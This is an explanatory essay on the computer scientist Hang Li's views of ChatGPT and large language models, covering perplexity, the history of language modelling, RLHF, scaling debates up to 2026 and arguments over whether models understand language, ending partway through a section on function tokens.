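# Hang Li on ChatGPT and large language models in 2023

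## Hang Li, his writings and the technology he was judging

Hang Li (李航) is a computer scientist who leads research teams at ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok. He works on search engines, dialogue systems and machine learning, and wrote a widely used Chinese machine-learning textbook. On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request, and Li commented on it publicly over the following months. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that, after training on a very large amount of writing, assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. Li had published an overview of language models four months before the release, so his opinions from before and after ChatGPT can be compared.

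His career began in Japan. *Hang Li's homepage* lists two degrees in electrical engineering from Kyoto University, in 1988 and 1990, and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Tokyo in 1998, earned while he worked at NEC Research. He worked at NEC from 1990 to 2001, at Microsoft Research Asia until 2012, and then at Noah's Ark Lab, the AI laboratory of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, before joining ByteDance in 2017. There he had been director of the AI Lab and had just become head of research when ChatGPT was new. He is a fellow of the main professional societies in computing, computational linguistics and electrical engineering. The China Computer Federation (CCF) gave him a 2023 award for his work on information retrieval, language processing and statistical machine learning.

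Speaking to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2023), Li described the ranking algorithm behind the search engine of Toutiao, ByteDance's news app. It learns from clicks, on the assumption that people click on relevant results. But people also click on whatever is at the top. Suppose readers always look at the first result but look at the fifth in only a quarter of searches, and they click the first in 10% of searches and the fifth in 5%. The first result gets more clicks, but readers who look at the fifth click it 20% of the time, compared with 10% for the first. Unbiased LambdaMART, which Li and three colleagues published in 2019, corrects for this by estimating the effect of position from the clicks while it trains the ranking model.

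He had also built chatbots. At Huawei in 2015, Lifeng Shang, Zhengdong Lu and Li trained a neural network on posts and replies from the Chinese site Weibo. Their *Neural Responding Machine* wrote a single reply to a single post, and the replies were grammatical and relevant for a little over 75% of the posts. At ByteDance his language team made the dialogue system for the Dali Smart Lamp, a 2020 desk lamp with cameras and a microphone. A schoolchild can point at an unknown word in a book and ask the lamp what it means. The lamp used separate trained models to understand the question, find an answer and manage the conversation, all of which ChatGPT did with one model.

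Li wrote the overview *Language Models: Past, Present, and Future* in English. It appeared in the July 2022 issue of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. (Li's homepage dates it to 2023 but gives the volume and issue number for July 2022.) He told ACM that he had written it in 2021, before OpenAI published its paper on InstructGPT, the model whose training method was later used for ChatGPT. The best-known language model in 2021 was GPT-3, which could continue a text impressively but was a poor assistant.

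The ACM interview, also in English, came out on 24 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. Only two of its sentences are about ChatGPT. Li said that its success "again demonstrates the great potential of language modeling for AI", and that the limitations of the approach were also evident, as his article had explained. The word "again" suggests that he took ChatGPT as further evidence for a view he already held, and he kept his earlier reservations. These included his belief that language models should borrow from the way the human brain handles language and should learn from pictures as well as text.

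In 2023 he set out his views in a Chinese-language essay, 《对语言大模型的若干观察和思考》 ("Some observations and reflections on large language models"), for the technology outlet 机器之心. This account of his views is based on the interview and his papers, not on the essay.

### What a language model computes

A language model assigns a probability to a piece of text. It does so one word at a time, by a rule that holds for any sequence of events:

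p(w₁…wₙ) = ∏ p(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁)

The left side is the probability of the whole text. The right side is the product of each word's probability given all the words before it. In practice, models work with tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, but the formula is the same.

If a model gives "the" a probability of 0.5 as the first word, "cat" 0.25 after "the", and "slept" 0.5 after "the cat", then the text "the cat slept" has probability 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or one in sixteen. To write text, a program draws the next word at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

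The joint probability is a poor way to compare models, since it shrinks with every added word. Researchers therefore use perplexity, which takes the length out:

perplexity = p(w₁…wₙ)^(−1/n)

For the cat example, the perplexity is 16^(1/3), or about 2.52. On average, a model with this perplexity predicts each word as well as a random guess among about two and a half equally likely words. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every correct word a probability of 1. Two models can be compared only on the same test text, split into tokens in the same way.

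Perplexity measures how well a model predicts what people write, and people write many false things. A model that gives a popular misconception a high probability may do well by this measure.

### From letter counts to GPT-3

The "past" in Li's title goes back about a century. According to the eScience Center's *Language Modeling* (2023), the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov counted 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* in 1913. He found that 43% were vowels, but the share was only about 13% directly after another vowel and about 66% after a consonant. Markov wanted to show that the laws of probability still work when each event depends on the one before. He had no particular interest in language, but a table of frequencies like these, which depend on the previous letter, is a small language model.

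The same idea applied to words instead of letters gives the bigram model, which looks back only one word. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science writes it as p(w₁)p(w₂ | w₁)…p(wₘ | wₘ₋₁), where each factor is estimated by counting in a collection of texts. The general name for models that look back further is n-grams. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1951 how to use them to estimate the entropy of a language, a measure of how hard its next symbol is to predict. He also had people guess the next letter of English passages, and estimated the entropy at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter for a reader who had seen the previous 100 letters. Perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy in bits, so Shannon's readers were in effect choosing among about 1.5 to 2.5 letters.

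A model that only counts word pairs gives any pair missing from its training text a probability of zero, and one such pair makes the probability of a whole book zero. Engineers worked around this by setting aside a little probability for unseen combinations. The linguist Noam Chomsky thought the problem went deeper. In 1957 he pointed out that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had ever appeared in English, so a statistical model would have to treat both as equally remote, although any speaker can tell which one is grammatical. This is a good argument against a model that only stores counts, but not against one that generalises from them. In 2000 Fernando Pereira fitted a simple model with hidden classes of words to newspaper text, and it made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one.

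At about the same time, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues found a more powerful way to generalise. They noted that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^50 possible ten-word sequences, which no amount of text could cover. Their neural language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and uses a neural network to compute the next word's probability from the vectors of the words before it. Training adjusts both the vectors and the network, and words used in similar ways end up with similar vectors. Training on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom therefore makes a sentence about a dog running in a room more probable, even if the second sentence never occurred in the text. On one standard collection of about a million words, the model's perplexity was 24% lower than that of the best n-gram model.

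The next developments owed a good deal to machine translation, as 夏 and 李 (2023) describe in the history of ChatGPT's technical origins in *ChatGPT 大模型技术发展与应用*. Translation research produced the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all later language models. Its central operation, attention, computes how much weight each position in a text should give to every other position available to it, then combines their vectors in those proportions. Earlier recurrent networks had to process a text in order, passing a summary from word to word. A Transformer can process all the positions of a training text at once, which made it practical to train on far more text.

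Researchers also changed what they used language models for. They had used them mainly as parts of larger systems, for instance to help a speech recogniser choose between two phrases that sound alike. Now they trained a model on a large amount of general text, which is called pretraining, and then adapted it to tasks such as answering questions or classifying documents. *An Overview of Language Models* (2023) distinguishes conventional models, which predict a sequence in order, from pretrained models, a wider class that serves as a foundation for other applications. That class includes BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in blanked-out words from the context on both sides and so doesn't follow the word-by-word formula.

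Li's teams were using BERT before ChatGPT was released. Soft-Masked BERT (2020), by Li and three colleagues, corrects spelling errors by first estimating how likely each character is to be wrong and then blanking it out to that degree. AMBERT (2021), by Xinsong Zhang, Pengshuai Li and Hang Li, processes the same text twice, once split into small units and once into larger ones such as phrases. These models analyse or correct existing text. ChatGPT descends from a different line, the GPT models, which only predict the next token.

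OpenAI kept making the models in that line larger. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and it could often do a new task from a few examples typed in before the question, with no further training. In *Large Language Models*, Shu, Li Ruixiao of Fudan University and colleagues write that perplexity falls predictably as parameters and training data increase, and they take this to imply better performance on a range of language tasks. That inference has been a useful rule of thumb, but lower perplexity does not guarantee better performance, and GPT-3 showed where the inference could fail. 夏 and 李 list the model's faults as output that was hard to control, false statements of fact and weak logical reasoning.

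### How a pretrained model becomes a chatbot

OpenAI never published a full account of how it made ChatGPT. It said it used the same method as InstructGPT with small differences in data collection, and the 2022 InstructGPT paper describes that method in detail. The linguist Yuan (2023) covers the same components in the same order in *Beyond Chatbots and Towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*.

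Pretraining is by far the largest stage. The model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. This lowers the average of −log p(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁), which is the logarithm of perplexity, so it lowers perplexity too. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The resulting model continues documents. If asked for the capital of Peru, it may well respond by asking for the capital of Chile, because many web pages list quiz questions one after another.

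Instruction tuning deals with that. People write instructions and good responses to them, and the model trains on these pairs, typically with the same next-token objective as before but scored only on the response. The set for InstructGPT had about 13,000 instructions, a tiny amount of text compared with the pretraining data. Yuan also discusses prompting techniques under this heading, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step. These techniques don't change the model's parameters, so they are better treated separately from training.

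Examples can only show the model what a good answer looks like. They don't tell it which of two passable answers is better, and people find it much easier to compare answers than to write them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, makes use of this. The model produces several answers to one instruction (between four and nine, for InstructGPT) and a person ranks them. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score r, such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

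1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula gives 50% if the two scores are equal and 73% if A's score is higher by 1. Search engineers had been using the same formula since 2005 to train ranking models on pairs of documents. Li's 2019 method belongs to the LambdaMART family, which grew out of that work, so he was already familiar with learning from people's preferences, though not with chatbots on this scale.

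In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so this process alone would eventually find answers that score well but read badly. The training therefore subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the chatbot's probabilities move away from those it had after instruction tuning.

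夏 and 李 present these later stages as a way to reduce GPT-3's faults. The case is straightforward for control over the output, because the examples and rankings reward following instructions. It is weaker for false statements, because the score reflects what the rankers preferred, and a ranker who cannot tell that a confident answer is wrong may rank it first.

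## Why he thought ChatGPT worked

In the January 2023 interview with ACM, Li took ChatGPT's success as evidence for language modelling, with some reservations. It isn't obvious that language modelling deserved the credit, because GPT-3 was also a language model and had been around for two and a half years without attracting nearly as much attention. The most visible change between the two was the tuning on written examples and human rankings. Explaining ChatGPT's success requires saying how much of it came from predicting text on a huge scale and how much from the tuning that followed.

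In the same interview, Li said that deep learning still had no solid mathematical theory, and that it needed one to "precisely explain the workings of deep learning". His fullest account came a year later in *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games*, where Liu, Sun and Li (2024) tried to describe every stage of training in the same terms. They credit the success of models such as GPT-4 to the Transformer, better training methods, abundant data and model size, and cite early experiments in which Microsoft researchers tried GPT-4 on a wide range of tasks. They take those causes for granted and focus their own argument on what each stage of training teaches the model.

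### Conversation as a game

Liu and colleagues treat a conversation as a game in which two players, the user and the model, take turns. The state of the game is everything written so far by either player, and each move adds one token to the end. A player's policy gives the probability of each possible next move in each state. For a language model, these are its next-token probabilities. All possible conversations form a tree that branches at every token. The probability of reaching a given point in the tree is the product of the probabilities of the moves leading to it, so the formula for the probability of a text also applies to a conversation with two writers.

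Each player's return is the sum of the rewards they collect. If the user's policy stays fixed, the user becomes part of the model's environment, and finding the best policy for the model is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem.

In this picture, pretraining is behaviour cloning, which means learning a game by copying recorded play. Most documents are not conversations. But many contain something like a question followed by an answer, and marks such as HTML tags can show where one ends and the other begins. The authors therefore regard the training text as a rough log of an enormous number of games. A model that copies all of them learns to play like the average answerer. It does so by maximising

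E_data[ log π(a | s) ]

where a is the token that came next, s is the text before it and π is the model's policy. The average answerer is not very good. The authors think the data worth copying anyway, mainly because there is so much of it.

Instruction tuning uses the same formula on different data. Human experts write the answers, so the model now copies something close to an ideal player. In RLHF there are no recorded moves to copy. The model plays, a reward model scores the result, and training changes the parameters in the direction

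E_play[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here ∇ log π(a | s) is the change that would make token a more probable, and Q(s, a) is the return the model can expect after choosing it. Without Q, and with recorded text in place of the model's own, this would be the imitation rule again. Unlike imitation, RLHF trains the model on its own text and gives more weight to tokens that led to better results. A model that imitates people can at best match them, but one that learns from scores can do better if the scores are right.

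This view explains why a pretrained model may respond to a quiz question with another quiz question. Pretraining scores the model on the questions in a document as well as the answers, so it learns both sides of the game. It also explains why one model can do so many tasks, since the training text mixes many different games and the model learns a policy for the whole collection. On this view, the model sees only part of the state. It has to infer what the user wants from the words, and a clearer prompt leaves less to infer. When a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, those steps become part of the state and can guide the next move.

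The game also suggests new kinds of training. A second model could replace the user, with a reward opposite to the chatbot's, so that it learns to ask questions the chatbot answers badly. The two models could also share a reward and learn to cooperate. DeepMind's program AlphaZero surpassed the best human Go players by playing against itself, and the authors ask, without answering, whether two language models improving together could also pass the human level.

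They report no experiments, and much of the paper redescribes known methods. Almost any system that predicts the next token will fit the description, so the fit is weak evidence for the framework. The framework is also imprecise about reward. Their summary gives the log-probability of a token as its reward, but in pretraining that number measures how well the model predicts a token somebody else wrote. A player rewarded this way for its own tokens would do best by writing the most predictable text it could.

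They suggested that rewriting raw text as questions and answers before pretraining might help, which is easy to test. Maini and colleagues tried something close to this in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). They had a language model rewrite web pages in several styles, including questions and answers, and found that pretraining on a mix of the original and rewritten pages was about three times faster. That is encouraging, but rewriting also cleans up messy text, which could account for much of the gain.

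A larger gap is that nothing in the game depends on the size of the model. Small and large networks copy the same average player with the same formula. The paper explains the tuning better than the effect of scale, since it gives no reason why large networks are so much more capable.

### What tuning can add

The paper's formula for RLHF leaves out the penalty that OpenAI used to keep the chatbot close to its instruction-tuned starting point. With the penalty, the objective is to maximise

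E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is an instruction, y is the chatbot's answer and r is the reward model's score. The first term favours answers that score well, and the second is the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the chatbot's answers, where π₀ is the model as it stood before RLHF. It is zero if the two models agree and grows as the chatbot comes to favour answers that π₀ thought unlikely. The number β sets how much this drift costs.

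The policy that maximises both terms together has a simple form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer 90% of the time and a good one 10%, and the good one scores one point higher. The share of good answers rises to 23% with β = 1 and to 94% with β = 0.2. But an answer that has zero probability under the starting model will never appear, however high its score.

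This is a reason to side with Li in crediting language modelling. Tuning of this kind changes the probabilities of answers the pretrained model could already write. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training gives the model access to it. But if a good answer takes hundreds of steps, each possible but unlikely, the pretrained model might not produce it once in a billion attempts. Training that makes such an answer routine does more than give the model access to knowledge it already had.

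OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT can support either side. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second). The two tuning stages together took about 65, less than 2% of that. Yet raters preferred the tuned model's answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the untuned model with 175 billion. The raters judged how well each answer served the request, mostly on the kinds of request OpenAI's customers sent, so their preferences show why a tuned model makes a better product but not that the small model knew as much as the large one.

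### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The argument for scale starts with a pattern that Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, published in 2020. When nothing else limits training, a model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. The loss therefore falls smoothly as models grow, by about 16% for each tenfold increase in parameters.

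Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did well. GPT-3, for example, did very poorly on a set of arithmetic problems until it reached about 13 billion parameters, when its score jumped. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent, and many people concluded that a big enough model differs in kind from a small one.

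Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that the jumps could come from the way researchers score the tests. An exact-match test gives no credit unless every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will get a ten-token answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Steady improvement per token therefore looks like a sudden jump after a long period of failure. When the three gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities on a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, both of which can make gradual progress look like a jump.

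Wei replied that a sum that is nearly right is still wrong, so exact match measures what users care about. That is fair, but the change inside the model may still be gradual. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues gave a better reply in 2024. They compared models by loss instead of size and found that on some tasks performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size. So some thresholds seem to be real, but they depend on how well the model predicts text, and adding parameters is only one way to improve that.

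Even so, nobody can tell from a loss curve which ability will come next. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve.

### Scaling in late 2026

OpenAI published that curve in November 2026, along with a stronger version of Li's view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki treats prediction and compression as the same task. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits to encode a text of probability p, so a text with probability 1/16 takes four bits, and a better predictor needs fewer.

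In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. Each model was tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code before it was tuned. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, or about 2% in perplexity. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, or about 14% in perplexity, so scaling up prediction is still producing gains.

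The years of slow pretraining progress are harder to reconcile with Li's emphasis. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, now writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, still finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

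Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a general capability index still rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models are similar, which Ivanov is not sure of, prediction and everything else have recently contributed about equally to progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers supporting evidence, since progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

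The 2026 acceleration may be partly catch-up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. Anthropic's curve fits that explanation. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, perhaps because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Techkoll also reports that METR found no matching break in two broad capability indices. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use the text they generate while working on a problem, which affects test scores but not loss. The measurement is also in doubt, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens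 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, possibly without correcting for it, and the test sample is small.

Better prediction also comes from better data and model designs, not only from bigger models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of the public model designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They suspect that careful data selection gives less of an advantage in large models, which have the capacity for plenty of mediocre text. They also think the new designs were mainly valuable for making very large training runs possible.

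## Whether language models understand language

A falling loss shows that a model is getting better at predicting text. Whether the model also understands the text depends on the definition of understanding, and Li gave none in his January 2023 interview with ACM. He said that human language understanding is "by nature, multimodal processing", meaning that it draws on sight and other senses as well as words. He expected a model trained on pictures paired with text to be more powerful than the language models of the time.

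He also specified the level at which he was comparing models with people. In the book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, by what steps, and with what physical parts. Marr's example was a cash register, which computes sums because a bill should come to the same amount whatever order the cashier enters the prices in. Two registers can compute the same sums by different steps, such as adding decimal digits from right to left or working in binary, and with different parts, such as gears or transistors.

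Li calls these the function, algorithm and implementation levels. He looked to the brain mainly for ideas about function, so he wasn't asking for artificial neurons that resemble real ones. This suggests a working definition, though he didn't spell it out: a system understands a sentence to the extent that it computes what a person computes on hearing it, such as what situation the sentence describes and what the speaker wants. That definition leaves consciousness aside and makes understanding a matter of degree.

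### A Transformer with two modules

Li told ACM that Broca's area of the brain handles grammar and Wernicke's area handles the lexicon, or store of words. He proposed a new Transformer with a similar division, in which a "Wernicke" module generates the meaning and a "Broca" module generates the words that express it.

If a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, the Wernicke module might represent the parcel as arriving, probably on Tuesday. The Broca module would turn that into "It should be there on Tuesday", a more formal sentence, or Chinese. An operator could correct the day before the sentence was written, or change the style without changing the facts. Li thought the design should solve the problem of controllable generation, which means getting a model to write what its user specifies. An ordinary Transformer has no separate stage for these changes because it determines content and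 wording together, token by token.

He also expected a model to need less data and computation if it learned sentence patterns and vocabulary separately, since language combines the two. For example, 100 patterns with one gap each and 1,000 nouns to fill the gaps make 100,000 possible sentences, but the model would have only 1,100 items to learn. The real saving would be smaller because neural language models already generalise between similar words. Words also differ in which patterns they fit. English speakers say "give the library a book" but not "donate the library a book", so a learner has to pick up some grammar word by word.

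The proposal has a gap between vocabulary and meaning. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a module that generates meanings has to represent who did what to whom. It would need much of the structure that Li's account of the brain assigns to the other area. Li said the design "must be very challenging" and didn't explain how training would keep the two jobs separate.

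Neuroscience no longer supports the division as he described it. The original evidence came from patients with damage around Broca's area, who tend to speak haltingly and with little grammar, and patients with damage around Wernicke's area, who tend to speak fluently but make little sense. In 1976 Alfonso Caramazza and Edgar Zurif found that the halting speakers also misunderstood sentences like "the girl that the boy is chasing is tall", where only the grammar shows who is chasing whom. Many researchers concluded that Broca's area was the seat of grammar. But in 1983 Marcia Linebarger and colleagues described four such patients who could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones quite well. In 2020 Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues reported brain scans in which every language region that responded to grammar responded at least as strongly to word meanings.

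Some researchers still think that different brain areas handle different parts of language. William Matchin and Gregory Hickok think that the brain builds sentence structure mainly in the temporal lobe, near Wernicke's area, and that Broca's area helps put words and endings in order for speech. Their account fits Li's two modules better than his own description of the brain does.

The evidence for a division between language and thought is stronger. Kyle Mahowald and colleagues, in an article that 51CTO published in Chinese as *在大语言模型中分离语言和思想* (2024), distinguish knowledge of a language's rules and patterns from the ability to use the language in the world. They argue that the two rely on different mechanisms in the brain. For instance, some people who have lost nearly all language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess. They judge language models to be surprisingly good at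 the rules but inconsistent at using language in the world, though this assessment predates most reasoning models. They also suggest that a model may need to develop specialised mechanisms to have humanlike language. If training can produce these mechanisms, engineers need not build them by hand.

Language models may not need to copy the brain's layout. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026), a review of computational neuroscience, considers current research limited because models and brains align in function but not in structure. This mismatch is hardly a problem for someone who takes ideas from the brain at Marr's function level.

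### A language of thought

A module that produces meaning before there are any words needs a medium in which to represent it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in an inner language, known as mental language or mentalese, which is distinct from English, Chinese or any other spoken language. One argument for this is that infants and animals seem to think without speaking. Another is that the sentence "visiting relatives can be boring" has two meanings, but a person who has one of those thoughts knows which one they mean. A third is that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn explained in 1988 by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that recombine by rules.

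Language models have something that resembles part of the mental language Fodor proposed. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same internal features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and other features selected the language of the answer. So the model has concepts that belong to no single language. But Fodor's hypothesis also requires a grammar that combines concepts into thoughts. Shared concepts are evidence only of a mental vocabulary, and a model that has them could approximate a mental language without having one.

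The philosopher Buckner suggests another role for language models. As part of a larger system, they could supply something like inner speech, the silent talking that helps people solve problems. People talk to themselves in English or Chinese, so this role doesn't require a mental language.

### What text alone can teach

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller think that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning in the first place. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) they define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, or what people want to get across by using them:

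M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M is the set of pairs that match an expression with an intent. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Intents concern things outside language, but the training text contains only expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn which expressions go with which intents.

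They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, though it has never seen the islands. One day it cuts the cable and takes one islander's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, it can reply that it's a great idea. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

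In-Mind's *Does ChatGPT think like humans?* describes the symbol grounding problem, the general form of this worry, which is that symbols need a connection to perception and action.

The bear example has turned out to be a poor forecast of what models would be able to say. Bender and Koller tried a similar message on GPT-2 and got useless continuations, but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could reply that the web, unlike the islanders' chat, is full of advice about bears. That is fair, but it doesn't justify the weakest step in their argument, which concludes from the absence of intents in the data that no system could infer them. People often infer things they can't observe from the effects of those things, and a text is an effect of what its author wanted and of the world the author lived in.

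Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the opposite view in 2023 with the example of a detective novel. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer, and the model has to predict the name. To do that well, it must have followed the plot and weighed the clues. On this view, text has regularities because the world does, so a sufficiently good predictor of text has to model the world.

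To check this, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT in 2022 on lists of moves in the game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. A second network could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error of less than 2%. When the researchers altered that activity to flip a disc, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

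*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), which also studies Othello, describes three ways a feature can develop in a model trained only to predict the next token. The feature may directly help predict the next token. The model may compute it early for use at later positions, which the paper calls precaching. Or the feature may appear at one position because the same circuit is useful at another.

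Good predictions don't guarantee a good model of the world, though. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained Transformers on the turns of taxi rides in Manhattan. The best models almost always proposed legal turns, but the street maps implied by those turns contained roads that don't exist. When the team closed 1% of the streets, so that some journeys needed detours, one model's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

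Li's remarks fall between these two positions. Bender and Koller would deny that ChatGPT's success is evidence of understanding. They would also expect little from Li's two modules if both learned only from text, because the meaning module would still have nothing outside language to attach its meanings to. They have less reason to object to training on pictures. Sutskever's argument supports Li's confidence in language modelling but makes a separate meaning module look unnecessary, since a good enough predictor should form its own representation of meaning. It also implies that pictures help understanding but are not required for it.

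The linguist Yuan has moved some way from one camp toward the other. In *人工智能大飞跃背景下的语言学理论思考*, Yuan (2023) held that effective language use has to be embodied, with words tied to a body and its surroundings, and that large language models couldn't serve as the interface for talking to robots. In the 2025 article *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么?*, Yuan argues that models can learn from text, such as sentences about tables and being hungry, how people interact with objects and sensations, and so build an approximate model of the world. Yuan compares the models to prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of things but can still learn something about them. Zhan (2026), in *从范式嬗变看语言学与人工智能的融合路径*, is more cautious and thinks that models still fall short of native speakers on regularities that surface patterns don't fully express.

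The computer scientist Christopher Manning probably comes closest to Li's position. He argues in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* that meaning comes in degrees. Somebody who has only heard that a shehnai is a kind of Indian oboe knows part of what the word means, but less than somebody who has seen and heard one. This view fits the Othello and taxi results better than a simple yes or no to whether language models understand language.

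### The case for pictures

If understanding comes in degrees, training a model on pictures as well as text should increase it, and Li's teams were working on this before ChatGPT. *Multi-Grained Vision Language Pre-training* (2022), by Yan Zeng, Xinsong Zhang and Li, describes a model that learns to match a whole image with its caption and to find the part of the image that a phrase describes, such as "man with a backpack". This links the phrase to something outside the text, though only to part of a photograph. A 2023 successor, X2-VLM, also handles video.

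It is less clear that such training improves a model's grasp of language. In 2021 Tian Yun, Chen Sun and Ellie Pavlick compared models trained on images and captions with counterparts trained on text alone, and found little difference on tests of language. Similarly, a person can learn a good deal about colour from what others say. In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked people who had been blind from an early age to judge how similar various colours were, and their answers roughly reproduced the colour wheel. But blind people can touch, hear and move about, and nobody has ever learned a language from text alone.

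Li also predicted more progress on multimodal models, and he was right. According to Jin's *以统一架构让AI学会“接龙” 我科学家为人工智能打造“通用大脑”*, the Emu3 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence converts text, images and video into tokens and uses one network to predict the next token. It has Li's multimodal training but not his brain-like architecture. Other scientists in China have wanted to move further from the standard approach than Li, who was trying to improve language models. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* covers their objections and argues that the country's alternative projects deserve to be taken seriously.

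### The function token hypothesis

Li's most detailed later work on what happens inside a language model is about memory. In *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) start from the linguists' distinction between content words, such as "Tokyo", and function words, such as "of" and "the", which mean little themselves but hold sentences together. Function tokens are roughly function words plus punctuation marks. Zhang, Lin and Li hypothesize that when a model generates text, function tokens activate whichever features of the preceding text best predict what comes next. They also hypothesize that during pretraining, learning to predict the content token after a function token drives the model to form new features.

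The idea behind it is that function tokens cut a text into chunks. A new chunk begins after "of" or a full stop, and the authors write that predicting its first token "requires understanding the meaning of the entire context up to that point". On this view, training on text alone can force a model to understand, at least in part. The paper doesn't mention Broca's or Wernicke's area.

To find features, the authors use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a weighted sum:

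y ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

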